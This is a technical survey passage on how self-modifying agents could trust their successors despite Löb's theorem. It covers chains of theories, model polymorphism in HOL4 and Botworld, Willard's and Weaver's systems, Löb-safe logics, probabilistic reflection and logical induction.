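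Each comparison is a finite calculation if a computer can compute the rewards, the weights and c as exact fractions. The second sum on the left has infinitely many terms, but it equals c minus the sum of the weights up to s.

Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Plan B earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, for a total of 1/2. Plan A earns nothing at the first or fourth step and 1 at every other step. After four steps, A has earned 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and can gain at most another 1/16, for a total of at most 7/16. This is less than B's 1/2, so the comparison with s = 4 and u = 1 fails, which shows that A is worse. If A also earned 1 at the fourth step, the two totals would be equal and no comparison would fail.

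### How far the trust can extend

Without discounting, the goal of eventually pressing the button has no such form. The agent then usually has no general argument for waiting, so it presses the button. If it does find a proof that a later agent will press it, the conclusion is true because the first agent's theory is sound.

Łełyk and Walsh describe exactly how much more each theory in such a chain can prove about the soundness of the next. A theory is 1-consistent if it is right whenever it proves that a checkable event happens at some step. It is 2-consistent if it is also right whenever it proves a claim of the form "there is a number x such that, for every number y, a checkable condition holds". A computer can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next one 1-consistent. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no computer can list such a sequence for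 2-consistency. A chain that a computer can list therefore cannot be sound if each theory has the full soundness schema for the next, as in Herreshoff's sequence.

The button example shows why. Suppose each agent can search through proofs without limit and presses only if its theory contains no proof that a later agent will press. Then "some agent presses" means that there is a step k at which no number encodes such a proof, so 2-consistency covers this claim. If each theory proved the next one 2-consistent, Yudkowsky's argument would apply and every theory would prove something false.

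Agents that search for proofs only up to a limit can do better. If a simple formula sets each agent's limit, whether an agent presses can be checked, so 1-consistency is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. In a chain of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next one 1-consistent, every theory correctly proves that a later agent will press. Some agents must therefore fail to find their proofs within the limit and press the button. The impossibility of trust for "eventually" goals thus depends on how much the agents can search, as well as on the goal.

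Łełyk and Walsh also point out that descending sequences generally rely on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that natural theories alone may not be enough to build one. This matters little for the proofs, but it makes the sequences strange models of trust, because an agent has no obvious reason to make its confidence in its successor depend on whether a particular number encodes a contradiction in set theory.

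### The four aims compared

| | Approves successors without end | Successors prove as much | Accepts reported proofs | Believes nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's sequence | Yes | No | Only from later theories | No |
| Parametric polymorphism | For goals limited to κ steps | Yes | If κ is above zero | Yes |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | For "at every time" goals | No | Only "for every" claims from later theories | Yes |

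In both sequences, as in the finite tower, each rewrite reduces what the agent can prove. Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and these ordinals never rise along the sequence. Since they cannot fall forever, they eventually stop changing. An agent that starts from that point can have endless successors of equal strength by this measure, although each proves slightly less than the one before.

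In both sequences, the agent can accept a lemma from a machine only if the machine uses a theory further along than the agent's own. Parametric polymorphism comes closer to removing this restriction. If the machine uses T_κ and displays a lemma φ that doesn't mention κ, the agent can prove κ > 0 → φ. It cannot conclude φ, but it may not need to. If its goal is for the world to be safe for κ steps, the goal holds trivially when κ = 0, and the agent can use φ when κ > 0.

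### Reflection in a proof assistant

These constructions exist on paper, and a working agent would need software to carry them out. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) took a step toward such software in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. They used HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. HOL stands for higher-order logic and refers here to a family of proof assistants based on Alonzo Church's type theory (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

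The work involves two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which the user proves theorems. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic, written in outer HOL, that treats formulas and proofs as data. Ramana Kumar and colleagues had already proved in outer HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that makes the axioms true. Getting from "inner HOL proves φ" to φ itself still required two more steps.

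One task was to show that inner HOL has a model. Outer HOL cannot prove this unaided, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets.

The other was to show that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that works through a formula from its smallest parts up and produces a theorem linking the two meanings at each stage. It has about 1,800 lines of code, plus about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. The program handles user-defined concepts, but not formulas about the collection of sets that makes up the model.

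After both steps, HOL4 can prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" for any other formula φ the user supplies, even a false one. If φ is false, the theorem implies that inner HOL has no proof of it.

A single use of this principle is not enough for a system that replaces itself repeatedly. The proof in outer HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal, but the proof in inner HOL cannot. Assuming two such cardinals in outer HOL allows proofs in inner HOL to assume one, and so on, which recreates the finite tower. Fallenstein and Kumar solve this with model polymorphism, which replaces the fixed number of cardinals with a variable t, much as parametric polymorphism uses κ.

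Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of

for every t, if t nested inaccessible cardinals exist, then Safe(t, v)

From the existence of such a proof, outer HOL can infer

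for every t, if t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals exist, then Safe(t, v)

To show that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, its designer must show that every version it permits is safe for t further updates. This follows from the second statement, which requires one more cardinal than the first, but one update has already happened, so the two changes cancel out. The new version can use the same principle to approve its own replacement, and it may also change the replacement mechanism.

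The original designer must still assume that t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals exist for every t. Set theorists can construct a model in which this is true by assuming a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal.

An earlier theorem prover, Milawa, could replace its entire proof checker, but only after proving that the old checker could prove everything the new one would accept. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested that their method would allow a looser requirement, that everything the new checker accepts is true. They left this for future work, along with a system that actually modifies itself.

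### Botworld

Kumar and Fallenstein then tried to build such a system in Botworld, a simulated world that Soares and Fallenstein had created to study self-modifying agents. Botworld is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life, but it contains robots that can construct, inspect, destroy and program other robots. A robot's program is part of the simulated world, so other robots can read or change it.

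The task was to construct a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a particular robot survives. The design was the suggester-verifier model. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, reported how far they had got:

| Component | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|
| CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation | Built |
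| A translator from logic to CakeML programs, with proofs of correctness | Built |
| A formal description of Botworld | Built |
| The suggester-verifier design | Built |
| A proof that the suggester-verifier works correctly | Partly done |
| Candle, a theorem prover that verifies itself | In progress |
| A library for model polymorphism | In progress |

The verifier was supposed to run whatever suggester program it received, but researchers were still working on a verified way to run new code during execution, so Kumar and Fallenstein inserted the suggester's text into the larger program in advance.

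Proof size was another problem. A suggester's proof had to include a description of Botworld, the robot's utility function and all the machinery of model polymorphism, written in the copy of the logic that Candle used. The 2015 software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein started an alternative that accepted as many definitions as possible as axioms instead of constructing them. They estimated that building a self-improving Botworld agent would take another four person-years. The tools it relied on had already taken more than 25.

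Two years later, the theorem about repeated self-modification was still unproved. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton 2019), Kumar said that proving it had been a massive undertaking, but that the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and better understood what a prototype would require. Researchers have since finished Candle and proved that it accepts only true theorems. A robot could therefore use Candle as a reliable proof checker, but the robot would still need the model-polymorphism argument to approve a successor that relies on the same checker.

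## Logics from which Löb's theorem cannot be derived

Löb's theorem still holds in the chains of theories, but they avoid its effects because each theory trusts a different one. A designer could instead try to change the logic so that the theorem no longer follows. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence and the three derivability conditions. Logicians who study knowledge and belief call D1 necessitation (a theory that proves φ also proves □φ), D2 distribution (□(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)) and D3 positive introspection (□φ → □□φ).

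In PA and stronger theories, the conditions used to derive Löb's theorem are all facts about proofs, so a designer cannot leave one out. To avoid the theorem, the designer must either use a weaker arithmetic or interpret the box as something other than provability, such as knowledge or belief.

Even that may not give the agent what it needs, which is the soundness schema □φ → φ. The logician Richard Montague proved in 1963 that the schema is inconsistent with self-reference and necessitation alone. Halbach and Horsten (2021), in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, set out a short version of the argument for knowledge, which works equally well for the box. Let G be a sentence for which the logic proves G ↔ ¬□G. The logic then proves each of these lines:

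1. □G → G, from the soundness schema.
2. □G → ¬G, from the construction of G.
3. ¬□G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G, from line 3.
5. □G, from line 4 by necessitation.

Line 5 contradicts line 3. The argument uses neither distribution nor positive introspection, so even if dropping one of them makes Löb's theorem underivable, the resulting logic may still become inconsistent when the whole soundness schema is added. Parent (2016), in *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation*, derives the contradiction without the necessitation rule as well.

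### Willard's self-verifying arithmetics

Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic. PA proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's theories treat addition and multiplication as relations, such as "x times y is z", and can prove facts about these relations without assuming that such a z always exists.

This affects the proof of Löb's theorem because positive introspection involves building longer proofs from shorter ones. If φ has a proof, the theory must show that the longer proof of □φ also has a code number. A theory that cannot prove that large enough numbers exist may be unable to do this.

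Willard then adds an axiom stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, but Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, proves that some weaker theories remain consistent. The result also depends on the form of the proofs. Ordinary proofs can use earlier theorems as lemmas because they use modus ponens, the rule that infers ψ from φ and φ → ψ. A semantic tableau proof, which cannot use earlier theorems this way, assumes that its conclusion is false and breaks this assumption and the axioms into simpler parts until every case ends in a contradiction.

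| Operations that provably always give a result | Can the theory verify its consistency for ordinary proofs? | Can it do so for tableau proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Adding 1 | No | Sometimes |
| Adding any two numbers | No | Sometimes |
| Adding and multiplying any two numbers | No | No |

The negative answers hold for all natural theories of each kind. Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others established the negative answers for ordinary proofs, and Willard established the one for tableau proofs by extending work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski.

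If a theory does not guarantee that any two numbers have a product, its proofs that very large numbers exist can be extremely long. Starting from 2 and squaring 100 times gives 2^(2^100), so a theory in which products always exist has a short proof that this number exists. With addition alone, a theory can double a number but not square it, and reaching 2^(2^100) takes about 2^100 doublings. Willard (2018) argues in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* that practical problems such as global warming never require short proofs about numbers this large, whereas a reasoner does need some grasp of its own consistency.

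That seems right for most engineering calculations, but an agent that verifies programs could not prove that a routine for multiplying whole numbers returns an answer for every pair of inputs. It would have to restrict the claim to inputs below some fixed size.

Willard's theories can still prove PA's theorems of the form "for every number, a checkable condition holds", once these are rewritten with relations. One way to arrange this is to add, for each such claim, the axiom "if PA proves this claim, it is true". An agent reasoning in such a theory therefore trusts the much stronger PA about these claims. It could approve a successor that reasons in PA, has a "never" goal and chooses from a short list of actions. But PA does not prove its own consistency, so the successor could not approve another PA agent by the same argument.

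The agent's trust in its own theory is more limited. Some of Willard's theories include an axiom that they never prove both a "for every" claim and its negation. Suppose an agent using such a theory sees a machine display a "for every" claim φ that the machine has proved in the same theory. The axiom lets the agent conclude that φ is irrefutable, meaning that the theory has no proof of ¬φ. This conclusion is true exactly when φ is, because a finite check would refute φ if it were false. But the agent's theory cannot prove in general that irrefutable claims are true. If it could, it would have the soundness schema for all "for every" claims, including the sentence G in Montague's argument, and would therefore be inconsistent. *An Unusual Reflection Principle for Self Justifying Logics* (Willard, 2012) states that no reasonable theory proves this part of the schema.

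A parent that shares such a theory with its successor can likewise prove that the successor will act only on claims that the theory cannot refute, but the parent needs those claims to be true. To conclude that they are true, Fallenstein's argument for "never" goals relies on the premise that if such a claim were false, a finite calculation would prove it false. Willard's theories, unlike PA, do not prove this premise.

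Willard admits that an axiom asserting consistency yields a one-line proof of consistency, and calls it an "instinctive faith" rather than a justification. The more serious limitation for an agent is that faith in consistency alone does not let it use what its successor proves.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic and adds a symbol for assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which in mathematics means a proof in the informal sense of a completely convincing argument. Let Wφ stand for "φ is assertible". The main principles are:

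- φ → Wφ, which Weaver calls capture.
- W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ).
- If every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the general claim.

Weaver leaves out the release principle, Wφ → φ, because accepting it would mean endorsing every justification, including those that rely on release itself, which Weaver regards as circular. For the same reason, Weaver also does not assume that every sentence containing W is either true or false. The system uses intuitionistic logic, in which a proof that ¬φ is contradictory is not always a proof of φ.

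For the sentence S, "this sentence is not assertible", the system proves S ↔ ¬WS. If S held, capture would give WS, but S also implies ¬WS. The system therefore proves ¬S, and by capture W¬S. In classical logic, ¬S would imply WS, so S and its negation would both be assertible, and so would 0 = 1. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the inference from ¬S to WS. Release would cause a contradiction even without classical logic, because WS → S and ¬S together imply ¬WS, which is equivalent to S.

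The system can prove a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. One axiom states that the other axioms are assertible, and by capture that axiom is assertible too. By distribution, any line of a proof inferred from assertible lines is also assertible. Weaver describes the system as verifying its own soundness in this sense. The system also proves that its consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

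Löb's theorem still holds for W in Weaver's system, because capture supplies both necessitation and positive introspection. So if the system proves Wφ → φ, it proves φ. But from "φ is provable" the agent may infer Wφ rather than φ, and under a new rule for action it treats Wφ as just as good a reason for acting as φ.

That is enough for an agent that sees a lemma on a display. It also handles the two statements that Weaver's looser licence could not. The first was that each test by the machine with the lamp provably ends in "no". The agent can now infer that, for each test, the claim that it ends in "no" is assertible, and therefore that the claim that all of them do is assertible. It may act on the assumption that the lamp never lights, even though it cannot prove this. The second was "φ or φ is provable". If φ holds, capture makes it assertible, and if φ is provable, the soundness result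 does, so the agent may act on φ.

If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves Wφ for a false sentence φ of arithmetic, however many W's precede φ. But this guarantee comes from outside the system. All its axioms remain true if every sentence counts as assertible, so a consistent system of this kind cannot prove any sentence unassertible, even 0 = 1.

Weaver acknowledges that approving a successor is harder than accepting a lemma. The successor could be allowed to prove theorems but not act on them, which would make it another machine with a display. For a successor that acts, Weaver introduces an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly one greater than the next. Ordinary natural numbers cannot be the values of these constants, because they cannot decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, since any one proof mentions only finitely many constants.

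The first agent may perform an action if it proves that the action implies the goal G with κ₁ W's in front, written W^κ₁G. The second agent needs only κ₂ of them. If b̄ means that the second agent performs action b, the first agent can reason as follows:

1. If b̄, the system proves b̄ → W^κ₂G, from the second agent's criterion of action.
2. If b̄, then W(b̄ → W^κ₂G), from line 1, because every theorem is assertible.
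3. If b̄, then Wb̄, by capture.
4. If b̄, then W^κ₁G, from lines 2 and 3 by distribution, because κ₁ = κ₂ + 1.

The first agent may build the second if the second is sure to take some action. The second may build a third in the same way, and all of them reason in the same system.

This design fails the button test. Suppose each agent waits if it can justify waiting and otherwise presses the button. If the next agent presses, G is true, and repeated capture puts as many W's in front of G as needed. If the next agent waits, it has its own justification, and the argument above applies. Each agent can therefore justify waiting, and nobody presses the button. Parametric polymorphism avoids this because its agent has to allow for κ = 0, in which case only pressing now would suffice. In Weaver's sequence no constant can be 0, since each is one greater than another. The guarantee about false sentences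 does not prevent the failure, because it covers any definite number of W's and the constants have no definite values.

### Reasoners on the island of knights and knaves

The logician Raymond Smullyan studied self-trust by replacing theories that prove sentences with reasoners who believe them. In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, a reasoner visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells the reasoner, "You will never know that I'm a knight."

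If the native were a knave, the statement would be false, so the visitor would come to know that the native was a knight. That is impossible, so the native must be a knight. The visitor has worked this out correctly and so knows it. But then the statement was false, so the native is a knave.

This is Montague's argument told as a story. If k stands for "the native is a knight", the statement makes k equivalent to "the visitor does not know k". The sentence about the visitor's knowledge comes from a conversation, so it needs no code numbers.

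Smullyan classifies reasoners by what they understand about their own beliefs. Type 4 reasoners satisfy distribution, necessitation and positive introspection. In *Forever Undecided*, he calls a reasoner stable if it believes p whenever it believes that it believes p. An agent that accepts φ whenever it has proved □φ is stable in this sense.

### Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) takes up Smullyan's comparison and argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and Bφ means that it believes φ.

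S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has distribution, necessitation, the truth axiom Kφ → φ, and negative introspection, which states that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. Together these imply positive introspection, so if the logic also has self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows for K. Necessitation applied to the truth axiom gives K(Kφ → φ) for every φ, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence, including false ones.

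The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces the truth axiom with the weaker requirement that the agent never believes a contradiction. This requirement, ¬B⊥, is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. Necessitation gives B(B⊥ → ⊥), so by Löb's theorem the agent believes ⊥, which violates the requirement. Ahrenbach finds the same fault in S4, Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, and in a combined logic by Kraus and Lehmann.

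Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection, along with negative introspection, which could bring it back. The two proposed logics share these axioms and rules:

- Distribution holds for both K and B.
- Kφ → φ, so whatever the agent knows is true.
- Bφ → ¬B¬φ, so the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation.
- Kφ → Bφ, so the agent believes whatever it knows.
- Modus ponens applies, and so does necessitation for K.

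Each logic adds one further axiom that limits what the agent may believe:

| Logic | Added axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | An agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ |
| Supported | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | An agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ |

Suppose a witness believes that a car was red. In the first logic, the witness cannot also believe "I don't know that it was red". The second logic is weaker and describes an agent with inconclusive evidence. It allows the witness to believe both, as long as the witness does not know that "I don't know that it was red" is true. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom Bφ → BKφ as overconfident. That axiom would also restore positive introspection, because an agent that believes it knows φ would believe that it believes φ.

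### Testing the Löb-safe logics

The standard logics of knowledge and belief, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent only if someone adds self-referential sentences to them. In the usual versions, K and B are operators that attach to sentences, and nothing guarantees that there is a sentence L equivalent to KL → φ.

Ahrenbach answers that people can think about sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and that many of these logics already contain common knowledge, defined by a sentence like "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". The first point has some force, but the second does not establish the claim, because S5 remains consistent when common knowledge is added. The definition requires only that people know the sentence, whereas in the harmful sentences something depends on people not knowing them.

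The conversation on the island does not by itself make S5 inconsistent either. If the visitor knew that k was equivalent to ¬Kk, a contradiction would follow, so the logic implies that the visitor does not know this. This limit on knowledge is odd, because the visitor could hear the statement and know the rules of the island, yet still be unable to know what follows from them.

Ahrenbach uses a possible-worlds model to show that Löb's theorem fails in the Reasonable logic. At world w, the agent considers a world v possible. At v, where p is false, it considers only v possible. At w, the agent believes Bp → p but does not believe p, so Löb's theorem fails for B. If v is the only world the agent considers possible at w, the same model satisfies every axiom of KD45. By this test, Löb's theorem can't be derived in KD45 either, because the model contains no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach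 therefore adds such sentences when rejecting the old logics but leaves them out when testing the new ones.

Both new logics become inconsistent when the sentences are added, because they keep the truth axiom and necessitation for K. Montague's argument needs only these two principles and self-reference, so dropping positive introspection does not prevent the inconsistency.

The belief operator causes trouble as well. Ahrenbach's opening example is the sentence "the agent does not believe this proposition". Call it N, so that N ↔ ¬BN. Both logics then prove these lines:

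1. KN → N, from the truth axiom.
2. KN → ¬N, because the agent believes whatever it knows, and BN implies ¬N.
3. ¬KN, from lines 1 and 2.
4. K¬KN, from line 3 by necessitation, and hence B¬KN.
5. ¬BN, from line 4 and the axiom that limits belief.
6. N, from line 5.
7. KN, from line 6 by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

Treating knowledge as an operator, rather than as a predicate that applies to names of sentences, does not prevent inconsistency once the language contains sentences that refer to themselves. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, makes this point against the common view that Montague's theorem is a reason to prefer operators. Richmond Thomason proved in 1980 that, under plausible conditions, a consistent ideal believer cannot believe even a very weak arithmetic. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* gives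 a similar result for believers who do not believe all the consequences of their beliefs, so the problem does not always depend on distribution.

One could repair the logics by giving up necessitation for K. Halbach and Horsten find that rule implausible for knowledge. They think the usual defence of the rule assumes that any justified true belief is knowledge, and they offer the sentence G, read as "G is not known", as a counterexample, because someone who follows the proof of G has a justified true belief in G but does not know it. This objection makes sense for human knowledge, but it does not help an agent whose knowledge consists of what it has proved, because necessitation then just means that the agent can check its own proofs.

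Suppose a designer keeps self-referential sentences out of the language, so that the new logics are consistent. If the successor A0 acts only on what it knows, the truth axiom lets the parent infer b̄ → G from K(b̄ → G) and approve A0. But S5, which includes positive introspection, allows the same step, so positive introspection was not the obstacle. The parent must also establish that A0 acts only on knowledge. If A0 acts on proofs, the parent must show that whatever A0 proves is true, which again requires the soundness schema. If A0 acts on belief instead, no axiom lets the parent infer b̄ → G from B(b̄ → G).

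## Self-trust in degrees: probabilities in place of proofs

A parent that acts on proofs needs □φ → φ as a premise about its successor, and neither a chain of theories nor a weaker logic safely provides the whole schema. People can trust each other without such a guarantee, as when someone trusts a colleague who is usually right but still expects a few of the colleague's claims to be false. An agent that reasons with probabilities could trust its later self in the same way if it could consistently believe something like "if I come to think φ is 95% likely, then φ is about 95% likely". It would first need a consistent way to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

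### Knowing one's own probabilities

Let P(φ) be the probability a system assigns to the sentence φ. Suppose the system's language has a symbol for P, so it can assign probabilities to sentences such as "P(φ) < 0.3". Ideally, the system would be certain of every true sentence of this kind, but self-reference makes that impossible. Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it W, so that W ↔ P(W) < 0.3.

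- If P(W) is below 0.3, the system is certain that it is. The system is then certain of W, so P(W) = 1.
- If P(W) is 0.3 or more, the system is certain of that too. It is then certain that W is false, so P(W) = 0.

Both cases are contradictory. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way around the problem, found by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a theory cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their reflection principle requires certainty only about open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. For all fractions a and b,

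if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

W can now have a probability of exactly 0.3. Any open interval that contains 0.3 extends on both sides of it, so the system can be certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001 without being certain whether it is below 0.3. The system gives a 30% chance that P(W) is very slightly below 0.3, so W has a probability of 0.3, as required. Any other value of P(W) still leads to a contradiction, because the system could then be certain which side of 0.3 P(W) was on.

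A fixed-point theorem shows that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for all sentences at once, but it gives no way to compute one. Yudkowsky therefore warned in his post that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and could show an agent using it to modify itself.

A reader worried that the principle runs in only one direction, from the system's actual probabilities to its beliefs about them. One of the inventors replied that a converse holds, but with closed intervals. If the system gives any positive probability to a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P(φ) lies in that range. The inventor found the mismatch between open and closed intervals unsatisfying but accepted it as a modest limitation, similar to never relying on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead uses a truth predicate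 to state the principle that an agent is certain of its own probabilities.

### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

Stuart Armstrong asked in *Probabilistic Löb theorem* whether such a system has its own version of Löb's theorem. The natural candidate replaces "φ is provable" with "P(φ) is at least 0.9", so it would state that if the system is certain that P(φ) ≥ 0.9 implies φ, then it is certain of φ.

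A system that satisfies the reflection principle can be certain of "P(φ) ≥ 0.9 → φ" without believing φ. One example is φ = ⊥, a contradiction. The system gives ⊥ probability 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that P(⊥) is below 0.9. The if-clause of "P(⊥) ≥ 0.9 → ⊥" then has probability 0, so the system is certain of the implication but does not believe ⊥. In contrast, a consistent theory T cannot prove the corresponding sentence □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses T's consistency.

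The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at positive introspection, the step from □L to □□L. If P(L) is at least 0.9, the system is certain only that P(L) exceeds 0.8999, or any other number below 0.9. The self-referential sentence in the proof requires the exact bound, that P(L) is at least 0.9, so the next step does not follow.

Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not carry over to probabilistic reasoners, but point out that Armstrong did not prove that such reasoners tile. Avoiding the obstacle removes one reason for distrust, but the agent still needs a reason to trust itself.

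### The button and the bills again

The reflection principle leads to another version of the procrastination paradox. Suppose that at every step the agent reasons with the same P. As before, let Eₙ be the sentence "an agent presses the button at step n or later". The agent at step n waits if P(Eₙ₊₁) is at least 0.99 and otherwise presses, and the system knows this rule. Now suppose that P(Eₙ) is below 0.99 for some n:

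1. P(Eₙ₊₁) < 0.99, because Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ.
2. The system is certain that P(Eₙ₊₁) < 0.99, by the reflection principle.
3. The system is certain that the agent at step n presses, from line 2 and the rule.
4. P(Eₙ) = 1, from line 3.

Line 4 contradicts the supposition, so P(Eₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n. All the agents wait, and each is at least 99% sure that a later one will press.

*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar derivation for reflective oracles, with a threshold of 1. Fallenstein suggested limiting agents that use such oracles to goals, such as discounted ones, on which sufficiently late actions have little effect.

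The problem of choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill also arises with probabilities. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an agent that can take a sure $5 or accept a gamble that pays $10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true. G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1", so its probability is 0.1 and the gamble has an expected value of $9. But if the agent is certain to take the $5, it assigns probability 0 to accepting the gamble, and the reflection principle does not restrict what it believes on the supposition that it accepts. The agent can then suppose that G would be more than 50% likely if it accepted, which would make the gamble worth less than $5 and justify refusing it. Another participant in the discussion had encountered similar problems and concluded that the principle was too weak for agents that compare actions by conditional expectation.

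### A market in mathematical claims

A usable theory needs probabilities that a computer can calculate and that improve as it does more reasoning. Garrabrant and others at MIRI developed one called logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that ordinary probability theory has no room for uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of everything that follows from the axioms, including the 87,653rd digit of π.

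*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ will be worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. A theorem prover for a theory T runs in the background and outputs new theorems every day. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. If φ and ¬φ both cost 30 cents, for example, a trader can buy one share of each for 60 cents and be sure of getting a dollar.

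A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write out its trades for day n in time polynomial in n.

For example, suppose a slow program always outputs an even number. A trader could buy shares in "the output on input n is even" whenever they were cheap, and it would profit each time the theorem prover proved one of these claims. The prices of such claims must therefore approach $1, even if nobody could finish running the program on input n by day n.

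The main theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that for every such theorem prover, there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion. The algorithm that computes these prices simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets and combines them into one. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain never exceeds a dollar. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously as prices change.

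The continuity requirement also deals with sentences like W. For each day n, let Wₙ be "the price of this sentence on day n is below 30 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 30 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sell if it were clearly above. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 30 cents as n grows. In the long run it is so close to 30 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

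The machine with the lamp, which searches for a contradiction in T, shows how this kind of confidence differs from proof. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to T having no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. The inductor thus learns to expect the lamp to stay dark for longer than any period one can compute in advance. But its probability that the lamp never lights does not approach 1, because T does not refute the claim that the lamp will light.

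### Trusting later beliefs

A logical inductor's present probability for a sentence comes to match its estimate of the probability it will assign on a later day. If it gives equal odds to its later probability for φ being 0.9 or 0.3, its present probability for φ is about 0.6.

Philosophers discuss a similar requirement on rational belief, called Reflection, which is distinct from the reflection principle above. They disagree about whether someone who violates it can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to agents who are unsure of their own degrees of belief. For these agents, the answer depends crucially on whether they are known to act reliably on the beliefs they have.

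The self-trust theorem comes closer to what a parent needs. It concerns a sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write out efficiently, a probability p and a later day f(n). Let I be a number that measures whether the later probability of φₙ exceeds p. It is 0 if the later probability is p or less, 1 if it is clearly above p, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above. The theorem states that

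Eₙ(φₙ · I) ≳ p · Eₙ(I)

where Eₙ is the expected value on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose that the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of only 20%. It assigns a 10% chance to later giving φₙ a probability clearly above 95%, and otherwise expects the later probability to be below 95%. Then Eₙ(I) is 0.1, and the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The inductor must therefore give a probability of at least about 9.5% to "φₙ is true and I will be more than 95% sure of it". Dividing this by 10% shows that the inductor already considers φₙ at least about 95% likely on the condition that it will later be that confident, even though its current unconditional probability is 20%.

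The theorem would be false if a sharp cutoff replaced the gradual measure I. Let φₙ be "on day f(n) the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". Supposing that the later probability is 0.5 or more, the inductor should be certain that φₙ is false and should not defer to its later self. With a gradual measure, the inductor can trust its later judgement in general while recognising that its later judgement of a paradoxical sentence will be slightly off.

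All these results are about long-run behaviour and guarantee nothing about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the known bounds on the speed of convergence as poor. Their algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on. They call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

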